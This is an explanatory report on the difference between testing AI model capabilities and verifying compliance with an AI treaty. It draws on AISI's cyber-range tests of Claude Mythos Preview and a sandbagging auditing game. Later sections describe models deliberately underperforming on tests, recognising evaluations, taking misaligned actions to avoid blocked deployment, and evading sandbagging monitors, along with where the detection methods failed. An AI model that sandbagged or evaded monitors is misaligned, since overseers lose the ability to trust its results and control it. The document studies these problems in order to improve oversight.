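# Testing what AI models can do and verifying that states keep an AI treaty

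## What capability testing and treaty verification each try to establish

Governments examine advanced artificial intelligence for two different reasons. The first is to learn what a particular AI model can do. This is called capability evaluation, and several governments have set up public institutes for it since 2023. Testers give a model tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and score the results. The second reason is to learn whether another state is keeping a promise about AI. In arms control, this is called verification, and it means checking compliance with evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the inspected party. Nuclear and chemical weapons treaties have long included verification, but as of late November 2026 no AI treaty that includes it is in force, and none looks close.

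The institutes matter to treaty verification because they hold much of what governments know first-hand about testing the strongest models. If states ever agreed to limit AI, the institutes' staff would be the obvious choice to check compliance. It is less clear that they could do it, because testing and verification have little in common beyond their vocabulary. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of national rules, defines evaluation as measuring what a model does and verification as checking whether claims about it hold. The survey still codes both as a single area because legal instruments often treat them together. Combining them is probably harmless in domestic law, but between rival states, one of which may be hiding a breach, the difference determines what an inspector has to examine.

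### Weights, training and compute

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. To train a model, computers run examples through it and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve its outputs. Inference means running the trained model to get outputs, which doesn't change the weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model.

Both processes use compute, the computing work that engineers count in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it used. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the threshold in the EU's AI Act, which singles out models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros).

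The total number of operations is the product of the number of chips, the operations each can perform per second, the fraction of that speed they achieve in practice, and the seconds they run. Take a chip that can perform 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and assume it achieves 40% of that. Ten thousand such chips perform 4 × 10^18 useful operations per second and reach 10^25 in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A thousand of them need about 290 days. A limit in FLOP therefore does not limit the size of the building that houses the chips, which will matter to anyone looking for a hidden one.

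People who design verification schemes are still drawn to compute, for reasons given in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. Advanced models need enormous amounts of it, and chips are physical and countable, while data and algorithms are easy to copy. Production is also concentrated, with one Taiwanese company, TSMC, making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. But the same chips can be used for both training and inference, so counting them doesn't show what they were used for.

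### Two questions about one model

Suppose a state has declared that its largest training run of the year used 10^25 FLOP and produced a certain model. A tester checks whether that model can carry out a network attack, while a treaty inspector checks whether the state trained anything larger than it declared.

A capability tester tries to establish whether a model can do something, such as break into a practice network. One success under fair conditions shows that it can. A treaty inspector tries to establish that a state made no undeclared runs. Finding one would prove the state's declaration false, but no single observation can prove it true, because the declaration covers everything the state did all year.

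Testers and inspectors therefore examine different things. A tester needs the model, or at least a connection to it. An inspector has to examine all of the state's computing activity, because any breach would involve a different model in another place, which the inspector could miss even with full knowledge of the declared model's weights. That activity may extend beyond the state's borders. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that developers can rent data-centre capacity in other jurisdictions to get around checks based on location.

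*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of verification and enforcement methods, uses 10,000 H100-equivalents as the size of the smallest site an outside observer could find, but notes that this figure rests on one analysis of open sources. That analysis shows that detection is possible at that scale but does not establish the smallest detectable facility. By the arithmetic above, a site of 10,000 chips could cross the EU's threshold in a month, and a site of 1,000 chips could do so in ten months. The figure gives no assurance that anyone would notice the smaller site.

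Treaty inspectors depend far more than capability testers on evidence controlled by the party they are checking. In an evaluation, the developer has usually agreed to the test and supplied the model, and the tester chooses the tasks and watches the results come in. Deception is still possible, because a model may underperform on purpose or its developer may arrange for it to (both are called sandbagging). In a treaty inspection, the state owns the sites, employs the staff and keeps the logs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), an engineering paper on monitoring the data that enters and leaves a group of AI chips, says the verifier must check both that the inspected party could not have tampered with the evidence and that the party's claims are consistent and accurate. Institutes have plenty of practice at something like the second check, but the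 first is mostly new to them.

Inspectors can also cheat. A state that hosts leading AI companies might inspect them leniently, or use an inspection abroad to spy on rivals' methods. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* gives this risk as a reason for countries without such companies, including Australia, to take a leading part in verification. An inspected state therefore has some reason to refuse access even when it has nothing illegal to hide.

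A negative result is weak evidence in both capability testing and treaty verification, for different reasons. When a model fails to attack a network, the tester learns only that it failed with those tools, prompts and number of attempts. Testers respond with more elicitation, which means trying to get the model to show its full ability, and each serious extra effort makes continued failure stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability. In treaty verification, searching a declared data centre more thoroughly doesn't help the inspector if the illegal run took place somewhere else.

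The value of a clean inspection result depends on the detection probability, which is how often the check catches a real breach, and the false-alarm rate, which is how often it signals a breach when there is none. As a hypothetical example, suppose other states put the chance of cheating at 20% before the inspection, and the false-alarm rate is 5%. If the check catches 90% of real breaches, a clean result lowers the estimated chance of cheating to about 2.6%. If it catches only 30%, the estimate falls to about 16%, so the inspection adds little. *How to Catch a GPU* lists active concealment as under-investigated, so any figure for the detection probability against a state that is hiding its work should be treated as a guess for now.

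The consequences of error differ too. If a tester misses a dangerous ability, the developer may release the model with inadequate safeguards. Overstating an ability may cause a delay or a needless restriction. Both errors are bad, and the first could be very bad, but another team can soon test the model again. When an inspector misses a breach, the states that comply keep restraining themselves while a rival moves ahead. An inspector who reports a breach that didn't happen falsely accuses a government of breaking a treaty.

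False alarms also become a bigger problem as trust improves. If the prior suspicion of a breach were 2% instead of 20%, an alarm from the better check described above would point to a real breach only about 27% of the time. What the parties should do after an alarm is an open problem. *How to Catch a GPU* covers detection but not the response, and it doesn't cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

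The two tasks would overlap in one case, if a treaty limited what models can do, either as well as or instead of the compute that goes into them. Verification would then have to include capability tests, but these would cover only the models that the inspector knows about.

### What the institutes are allowed to do

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The British one became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. BABL AI's *International AI Safety Coalition Renames Itself to Emphasize AI Evaluation Science* links that change to a sharper focus on national security. The American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST. CSIS describes such institutes as publicly funded bodies that do technical research, test models with companies before release,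 and give guidance to the public and private sectors.

Capability testing depends on developers' agreement. Elizabeth Kelly, who directed the American institute in 2024, told CSIS that all the leading developers had committed to work with it on tests. Such commitments are useful, but developers can narrow them or let them lapse, and AISI lost early access in 2026. Neither AISI nor CAISI has the power to inspect a company's data centres against its will, let alone a foreign state's.

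Australia is the clearest example of the gap because it has both kinds of institution. Its AI Safety Institute, announced in December 2025 with funding of $29.9 million over four years, is an advisory body that is not backed by AI-specific regulation. Its Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office already deals with verification under nuclear and chemical agreements. The Lowy Institute notes that the AI institute has no explicit verification mandate and that nothing connects the two bodies. The EU's AI Office is a partial exception among the institutes because it works under a statute, the AI Act. But that statute regulates developers and gives the Office no authority to investigate whether the United States or China is complying with a treaty.

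The institutes also work together through a network that Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, launched at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Its members first met in San Francisco that November. In December 2025 the UK government announced that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The Network still had that name when it met in Seoul in July 2026. China is not one of its ten members, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

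The Network's new name describes its work accurately. Around the Seoul meeting, it completed its first best-practice guidance for third-party evaluators, which covers how to define a test's purpose, choose benchmarks, make results comparable, improve elicitation, and run and log tests. All of this would help a treaty body that already had access to a model and needed a score that other countries would accept, but the guidance doesn't cover how to find a model that a government has hidden.

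### The US-China dialogue

AI safety talks were one of the main results of the meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In late September, after Xi visited Washington, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a bilateral channel for reporting incidents. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general.) The Chinese version, as quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, has the same two elements but calls the first the "China-US AI Dialogue".

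The dialogue exchanges views and the incident channel carries whatever its users choose to report, so neither is verification. The channel was not yet working in mid-November, according to people briefed on the preparations who spoke to Reuters, as cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The institutes do this kind of work. Both governments seem to find it the easiest part of the subject to discuss, and comparing test methods does not oblige either of them to open a data centre.

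The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement after the talks included this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Even a written version would be hard to check, because an inspector would have to know which decisions count as major and see inside a military command system at the moment of use. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, detailed regulation of mobile AI-enabled devices in areas such as weapons would probably face severe political obstacles.

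Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump has declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so a treaty in that period would require a large change in Washington's position.

### From governance goals to checkable claims

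Researchers have gone further than their governments. On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published a paper by twelve Chinese and Western authors (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. The paper draws on past cooperation between the two countries, examines how AI governance goals can become "concrete, checkable claims", and discusses three complementary ways of verifying them.

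Much of the difficulty lies in turning a goal into a checkable claim. No inspector could report on a goal like "Develop AI responsibly." "No one in this country used more than 10^25 FLOP on a single training run between January and December" is much closer to a checkable claim because it fixes a quantity, a territory and a period. It still needs definitions, such as whether two shorter runs that build on the same weights count as one, and whether a run on chips rented abroad counts. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) restrict the scale of training in a draft agreement led by the United States and China, with verification as a key part because the parties would not trust each other.

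Narrower claims are easier to verify. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) sort claims about chips into location (whether the chips are still where their licence allows), user (whether the company that buys or rents them is legitimate) and use (whether anyone is running prohibited work on them). They looked for methods that could be in place for American export controls within about a year, and they suggest that the same methods could help monitor future international agreements. Claims about use are closest to what a treaty inspector wants to know. They are probably also the hardest to check, since knowing where a chip is doesn't show what it is computing.

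Shih and colleagues call their three approaches oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. These labels fit fairly well with methods other researchers have described. Oversight would include human auditors and perhaps legal protection for whistleblowers; the UN Scientific Advisory Board lists both. Auditors need some access and some trust. Proof suggests records that a developer cannot easily falsify, such as cryptographic audit trails, which let an outsider confirm a statement about a computation without seeing the secrets in it. Infrastructure suggests equipment at the site, such as the tamper-detecting power meters the Board mentions. The *Verification for International AI Governance* report outlines a scheme with special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and a separate data centre, which both sides have verified, for computations that must stay private.

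Of the three, only oversight resembles what the institutes do today, and it depends most on the inspected party's cooperation. The other two are mostly engineering projects at very different stages. The joint paper acknowledges that its mechanisms vary in maturity and need further research and testing. Experts disagree widely about verification built into the chips. The most optimistic estimate the UN board reports is mass production within two years at a cost of tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic experts think it is impossible.

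## How the UK institute tested Claude Mythos Preview

In spring 2026 the British institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model supplied by the American company Anthropic, before Anthropic deployed it. The testers had the model try to take over a practice computer network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that it took over the whole network in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. Anthropic then supplied a newer saved version of the model, which succeeded in six of ten attempts, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May.

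Few capability evaluations have much better conditions than this one had. The developer cooperated, the tester had years of practice, and it was clear when the task was complete.

### Choosing the threat

Evaluators first decide which harm to look for. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, recommends, as a rule of thumb, concentrating on the risks with the greatest potential for harm, especially where government has expertise that others lack. Cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons fit this description.

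Staff then trace how a particular ability could lead to real damage, which they call risk modelling, and use the result to design the test. If the concern is an inexperienced attacker, the prompts should read like an inexperienced person's, and AISI suggests taking them from recordings of such users. Testers need to work much harder to bring out the model's full abilities when the concern is a well-funded group. Detailed risk modelling often requires sensitive information about attackers, which gives a government body an advantage over most outside researchers.

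Testing a model by letting it cause real harm would be dangerous, so testers build a substitute and have to argue that it resembles the real thing. AISI has done this for cyber attacks since 2023, making the substitutes harder as models improved. It began by questioning models in a chat window, then moved on to "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to find text hidden in a vulnerable computer system. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

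Each of these exercises tests a few skills in isolation. A real intrusion links dozens of steps across many machines and can take human experts from hours to weeks. The institute therefore built practice networks, known as cyber ranges.

### Building the task

The range in the headline result, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from a first survey of the network to full control. The attacker's goal is to extract sensitive data from a protected internal database. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

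Software scores each attempt by how far the model gets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the institute, describes the 32 steps as forming nine milestones. A pass-or-fail score would have been zero for every model before Mythos Preview and then risen suddenly without warning, whereas counting steps showed the earlier models getting closer. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in April, completed an average of 16 steps, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview.

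### Elicitation

A language model only produces text, so testers need software that turns the text into actions. The model writes a command, the software runs it on a virtual machine equipped with standard security tools, and the output goes back to the model. This repeats until the model finishes or uses up its budget. When the record of an attempt grows too long for the model to process, the software replaces the older part with the model's own summary of it. The software also tells the model whether it has completed the task, but doesn't reveal partial progress.

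All these choices affect the score, and making them well is a large part of elicitation. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists other techniques, such as prompting the model to break a task down, choosing the best of several answers, or having several copies of the model criticise one another. AISI cites research estimating that the gains can match those from using five to twenty times more compute in training.

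Elicitation can also inflate a score if testers tune their prompts on the same tasks they later use for scoring, so the institute uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring. Its checklist also includes setting a baseline, running a pilot study and reporting the techniques that didn't help.

Some of the work depends on the access the developer provides. In 2024 AISI said that evaluators need a "helpful only" version of the model as well as the version meant for release, the ability to switch safeguards off, and access to fine-tuning, which is further training for a chosen purpose. Without these, a tester may mistake a refusal for an inability. Even with them, the institute thought it was far from being able to claim that its tests showed the most a determined attacker might get from a model.

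### The compute budget for each attempt

Each attempt on the range had a budget of up to 100 million tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and the count covers everything the model reads and writes, including its reasoning. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished The Last Ones on a budget of less than 30 million tokens. If the testers had stopped every attempt at 10 million, they would have reported that Mythos Preview could not complete the attack.

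Ten million tokens is already four times the cap the institute uses when it compares models over the years. The institute sets a cap partly because of cost. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on joint work with the security company Irregular, reported in March 2026 that an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. That is cheap for one attempt, but a full evaluation needs many tasks and several attempts at each. Models solved around 8% of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

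The returns also diminish as the token budget grows. Each doubling adds roughly the same amount to the success rate, so going from 50 to 100 million tokens raises the rate about as much as going from 5 to 10 million, but takes ten times as many extra tokens.

A low token cap reduces a model's success rate most on long tasks. AISI found that, at least in cyber security and software engineering, the compute a model needs to complete a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human needs. The institute estimates how long a task can be, in expert working time, before the model's success rate falls below 80%. For one recent model, this limit rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 4 hours with 50 million, with no change to the model's weights.

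More compute helps much more on some tests than on others. In the experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, raising it from 16,000 to 10 million added only 0.3 points. According to AISI, extra compute helps where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. Testers therefore can't use one token budget for every kind of ability.

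If a model's score is still rising when the attempts end, the budget was too small and the score is only a lower bound. AISI reported in April that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. For the newer checkpoint, McFadyen and colleagues found over five attempts that average progress levelled off within the budget, short of the full 32 steps, but in its May post AISI expected recent models to keep improving beyond the limit. A plateau with one set of agent software doesn't rule out further gains with another.

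### What ten attempts can establish

A model's output is partly random, so it may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Testers repeat the attempt to estimate how often the model succeeds, but ten attempts give only a rough estimate.

| Model | Report | Completed runs of The Last Ones | 95% range for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | up to 26% |
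| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

The last column is calculated from the counts with standard formulas. For three successes in ten, the lower end of the range is the success rate at which three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time.

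For ten failures the calculation is short enough to do by hand. If the true chance of success on each attempt is p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)^10. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. A model that would succeed one time in four could therefore fail all ten attempts without anything very unusual having happened. (This is a one-sided bound, because with no successes the only question is how high the rate could be.)

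These uncertainty ranges are wide enough to make some comparisons unreliable. If both checkpoints had a true success rate of 45%, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between three and six completions about a quarter of the time. The institute's other test range, "Cooling Tower", provides better evidence of improvement. It includes operational technology, the systems that run industrial equipment. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections and couldn't complete the range, but the newer checkpoint completed it in three of ten attempts. The average number of steps is also more informative than the number of completions alone, because it includes progress made in attempts that fell short.

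More attempts would narrow the ranges, but slowly. It takes 59 failures in a row to bring the upper bound below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%. Low rates still matter when an attacker can keep trying. With a 5% success rate, ten attempts would all fail about 60% of the time. At the same rate, an attacker who made fifty attempts would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the failures didn't alert anyone.

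The institute has tried to use its test attempts more efficiently. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool that ends testing once an estimate is precise or stable enough. In trials on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by between 57% and 97%. The tool requires more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%, because a safety test may be meant to find a single rare success.

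### What successes and failures prove

One completed attack shows that the model can complete that range, if the range worked as its builders intended. A badly configured machine could open a shortcut or block a legitimate route, so someone has to check what happened. AISI's *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025) mentions thousands of transcripts from its agent tests. The *Analysis* page in the documentation for AISI's testing software recommends scanning transcripts for misconfigured environments, refusals, and signs that the model recognised it was in a test.

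The range had no active defenders and lacked security tools that real company networks often have. The model faced no penalty for actions that would have triggered an alarm. The testers also gave it access to the network at the start and explicitly told it to attack. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable business systems once it had access to them. The institute would not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones, and said it was planning ranges with monitoring and live responses to intrusions.

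Some of this restraint comes from the procedure. AISI said in 2024 that its staff write and approve an experimental plan and a draft report before they start work with the model. These include the scoring rules and the kind of headline claims they expect to make. AISI gave time pressure and quality control as its reasons, but the practice also makes it harder to choose a flattering or alarming analysis after seeing the results. In the same text, AISI judged that the science was not mature enough for an evaluation to certify that a system is safe.

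Failures are even weaker evidence than the 26% bound suggests, because the bound holds only for the set-up and budget that the testers used. For example, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest tasks in the institute's suite of narrower exercises. AISI reported that when the testers removed the cap, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt. Repeating the capped test on that task, however many times, would still have underestimated the model's ability.

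New elicitation methods can also turn a failure into a success months after a test, even if the model's weights haven't changed. They can't overturn a genuine success, because the model has already shown that it can do the task. Deliberate underperformance is a separate reason to distrust failures, and a larger budget won't necessarily expose it. The result on Cooling Tower changed between April and May for a different reason, which was that the newer checkpoint was a different version of the model. The practical effect was similar for a government relying on the April result, because a statement about what Mythos Preview could not do was out of date within weeks.

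### What a treaty verifier could reuse

Inspect, the institute's testing software, is probably the easiest part to carry over to treaty verification. The institute released it as open source in May 2024. Researchers can use it to build repeatable tests with several steps, score them and compare models, and a companion collection contains more than 200 ready-made evaluations. The research groups METR and Apollo Research use it, as do other government bodies. Open code suits rival states because each side can read it and run it on its own machines. In June 2026 the institute also published a guide to the surrounding infrastructure, including how to isolate dangerous code, keep an audit trail of calls to a model, and host the largest models whose weights are public. Knowing how to host large models would help an inspector if a state ever handed over its weights.

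Inspect also produces the run records. According to AISI's documentation, each record contains the task, the model, the settings, every input and output, the scores, and the number of tokens used. Another team can use these to check how a score came about. AISI's current documentation says that, by default, Inspect saves the raw requests and responses only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that end in an error, so a verifier would probably want fuller records. Even complete records would cover only the tester's side of the exchange, so they can't prove which weights produced the answers if the developer runs the model on its own servers.

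Published results often leave out details that a verifier would need. McFadyen and colleagues looked at how 61 sources, including developers' own reports and public leaderboards, described their tests on the five benchmarks outside cyber security. They found that 42 of the sources didn't give a token limit. Without that number, two states arguing over a score might be arguing about different tests.

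The tasks are harder to transfer than the software. Their value depends partly on secrecy, because a state that knew the tasks could train a model to pass or fail them. AISI wants evaluators to be able to protect their tests, for example through guarantees that the developer won't log them. But a state under inspection would understandably want to know exactly what foreign officials were running on its model. Tasks can also become too easy. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest narrow exercises on every attempt, even under the 2.5-million-token cap, so they no longer measure its limits. A treaty that named a fixed test would need a way to replace it about every year, perhaps more often.

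The institute's knowledge of threats would help negotiators decide which abilities to limit and what evidence would show that a model had exceeded a limit. By the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had studied more than 30 advanced systems in areas including chemistry, biology and cyber security. Some of its knowledge of threats depends on secret information about attackers, which a government would be reluctant to share with the state it was inspecting.

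Checking a compute limit would mainly require knowing how much compute went into training, which the range doesn't measure. The score isn't a reliable basis for estimating it either, because training compute and inference compute can partly substitute for each other. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that it takes about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute to make up for one order of magnitude less training compute. At that rate, a model trained with a tenth of the compute could reach a similar score by using about 25 times as much compute during the test. The rate varies between tasks, and models with more training still do better with the same inference compute. A surprisingly high score might justify a closer look at a state's declaration, but it couldn't show that the state had trained with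 10^26 FLOP when it had declared 10^25.

The test also can't reveal whether the developer has another model. The institute could report the improvement because Anthropic gave it both checkpoints of Mythos Preview. If a state bound by a capability limit had shown inspectors only the earlier checkpoint, they would have correctly recorded three completions of The Last Ones and a failure on Cooling Tower, without learning that a stronger version existed.

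## When a model underperforms in its tests

Capability testing relies on the model doing its best. A model that sandbags could deliberately fail to take over a practice network, and the testers would record the failure as a lack of skill. Testers therefore need a way to detect or undo sandbagging.

### The auditing game

In December 2025 AISI published an experiment on this problem, run with the research organisation FAR.AI. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest between two teams of three or four people. The red team chose the tests and prepared five models. It trained two to underperform on some tests while keeping their full ability, and the other three were benign. The blue team, acting as evaluators, received the weights and test results of all five models and had to state, as a percentage, how strongly it suspected each one.

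Without the benign models, the blue team could have won by accusing every model. The red team also gave some models odd habits unrelated to sandbagging, such as using double negatives or switching languages partway through an answer, to see whether the blue team would mistake these for signs of sandbagging. To win, the blue team had to put its suspicion at 90% or higher for each sandbagging model and at 50% or lower for each benign one, and present evidence that a referee could follow.

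The blue team had 160 person-hours in the first phase, when it was not allowed to train the models, and 80 in the second, when it was. It didn't learn its results between the two phases.

| Model | What it was | Suspicion after phase one | Suspicion after phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Held back on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Held back on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, used double negatives | 92% | 92% |
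| Maple | Benign, switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

Two of the five models were sandbaggers, so calling all five benign would have been right for three. The blue team classified one model correctly in phase one and two in phase two. After phase one it reported that Cedar, a sandbagger, was "the only model that should be deployed", though it probably exaggerated its confidence because the rules rewarded suspicion above 90%. Of the models it accused, one in four was a sandbagger in phase one and one in three in phase two, both below the 40% expected from picking models at random.

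Those shares don't show how well sandbagging detection works in general. Taylor and Bloom point out in a commentary on the game that one blue team and ten models, including five from an earlier trial, are too few to estimate a detection rate. In that trial, the red team made only a token effort, and the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers and accused no benign model. The blue team's methods did much worse when the red team seriously tried to defeat them, and a treaty inspector would have to assume that kind of opposition.

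### What each kind of method found

The AI Security Institute's summary of the work, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, counts ten detection methods in three families: black-box, white-box and training-based. The researchers tried some of them only after the game, when they knew the answers.

Black-box methods use only what a model writes. The blue team read the test transcripts, by hand and with AI tools, and tried many prompts to see whether a score would jump. Neither approach exposed Cedar, whose wrong answers looked like the ordinary mistakes of a weaker model. The prompts raised the scores of some benign models more than Cedar's.

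Reading transcripts also produced false accusations. Baobab answered 49.9% of a set of hard science questions correctly, and an AI tool flagged that a score so close to half might be a deliberate attempt to avoid attention. Yew was a copy of a small model that the blue team already had as a trusted reference, with extra layers that only made it look larger. The team expected more from a model that large and became suspicious when Yew repeated commands that had already failed. An inspector who overestimates a state's AI programme could similarly wrongly suspect an honest declaration.

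White-box methods examine the numbers inside a model as it works. The blue team used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to separate the internal patterns of honest and dishonest statements. Probes gave Cedar high deception scores across many tests, although every black-box method had missed it. But double negatives also triggered the probes, as the red team had expected, and the blue team didn't trust the scores enough to act on them. The rules also barred the red team from training its models directly against white-box detectors, a restriction that a hostile developer wouldn't face. Nearly a year later, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still described probes as varying from model to model and generalising poorly across kinds of deception.

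Further training worked best. The blue team took one correct worked answer from a test, trained the suspect model on it, and ran the test again. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the team changed its verdict. The team ran out of time to do the same with the capture-the-flag exercises, the only test on which Oak underperformed. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

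Training a model on one test and measuring it on another was less dependable. It helped expose Cedar, which sandbagged broadly, but did not change Oak's score on the exercises it was failing. When a model sandbags selectively, an evaluator has to guess which ability is affected and train the model on that one.

### Removing sandbagging without proving it

Training on the test itself removed the sandbagging every time. It was less reliable for identifying which models had been sandbagging, because some benign models also improved. Baobab, for example, gained 10 percentage points on the science questions, so it remained under suspicion. On noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the computer opponent always played the same way and a model could copy the winning moves from the demonstration.

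For enforcing a capability limit, removing the underperformance might be enough. The verifier would report what the model could do after a small, fixed amount of further training, whatever the reason for its earlier low score. That is arguably the right quantity to limit, since anyone who obtained the weights could do the same training. The inspected state could object that the inspectors had taught its model the forbidden ability, and the noughts and crosses result shows that this isn't absurd. A treaty would have to settle in advance how many demonstrations inspectors could use and what the demonstrations could contain. A rise in the score wouldn't be enough evidence to accuse the state of deliberate concealment.

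Someone also has to supply the demonstrations. The blue team got them from a stronger model, but an inspector testing a country's best system might not have one. Taylor and colleagues add that good demonstrations may be impossible to produce for open-ended work such as research.

It isn't clear whether a real sandbagger would be harder or easier to deal with than the ones in the game. A model that held back in pursuit of its own goal might resist the training. But it would probably have to work out when and how to hold back, and it might do so in its chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers. Cedar and Oak wrote no such reasoning, because their training had already taught them when and how to hold back.

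### Models that recognise a test

A model that decided for itself to hold back would first have to recognise that it was being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, a term that doesn't imply consciousness. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen of Apollo Research and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI traced it through a part of the training of OpenAI's model o3 in which the model was rewarded for solving hard tasks. This came before any safety training. In alignment tests, which examine how a model chooses to behave, the share of samples in which o3 wrote that it seemed to be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during this period, according to the post on OpenAI's research blog.

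In capability tests, the same rate stayed at zero throughout, so the figure is not evidence that o3's capability scores were too low. However, a broader behavior, reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the work, increased in both kinds of test.

Another result in the post bears more directly on sandbagging. In one scenario, the model learns that a high score will block its deployment, but nobody gives it a goal to protect. The rate of misaligned actions rose from 1.7% at the end of that stage of training to 10.8% in the released o3. This shows that a model can hold back without anyone telling it to, but not how often o3 would do so in an ordinary test, because the scenario was built to tempt it.

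Evaluation awareness has since become more common. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Apollo found it in 41.1% of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had seen were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. OpenAI also reports that Astra, when instructed to underperform, could evade monitors designed to catch sandbagging. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often wrote that it was being tested.

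How much this awareness changes behaviour is still disputed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often a model took covert actions, and others in which it made little or no difference to the answers of models with public weights. In simulated cyber exercises that AISI ran on Astra, the model often considered whether its surroundings were real, but AISI couldn't yet tell how far this influenced its actions. The direction of the error can also vary, since a model might behave worse in a test because it has concluded that nothing real is at stake.

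Counting written remarks also misses cases where a model recognizes a test but doesn't write that down. Researchers can instead show a model transcripts from tests and from ordinary use and ask which are which, but *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that details of this method can distort the results. Changing which model wrote the ordinary transcripts could change the ranking of the models under study, and a question that worked well with one model could do little better than chance with another.

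Training meant to make models more honest can also make their test results harder to interpret. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) notes that when OpenAI and Apollo trained models against scheming, covert behaviour fell while situational awareness rose. Part of the apparent improvement may have come from the models getting better at noticing tests.

### A score that depends on how testers treat cheating

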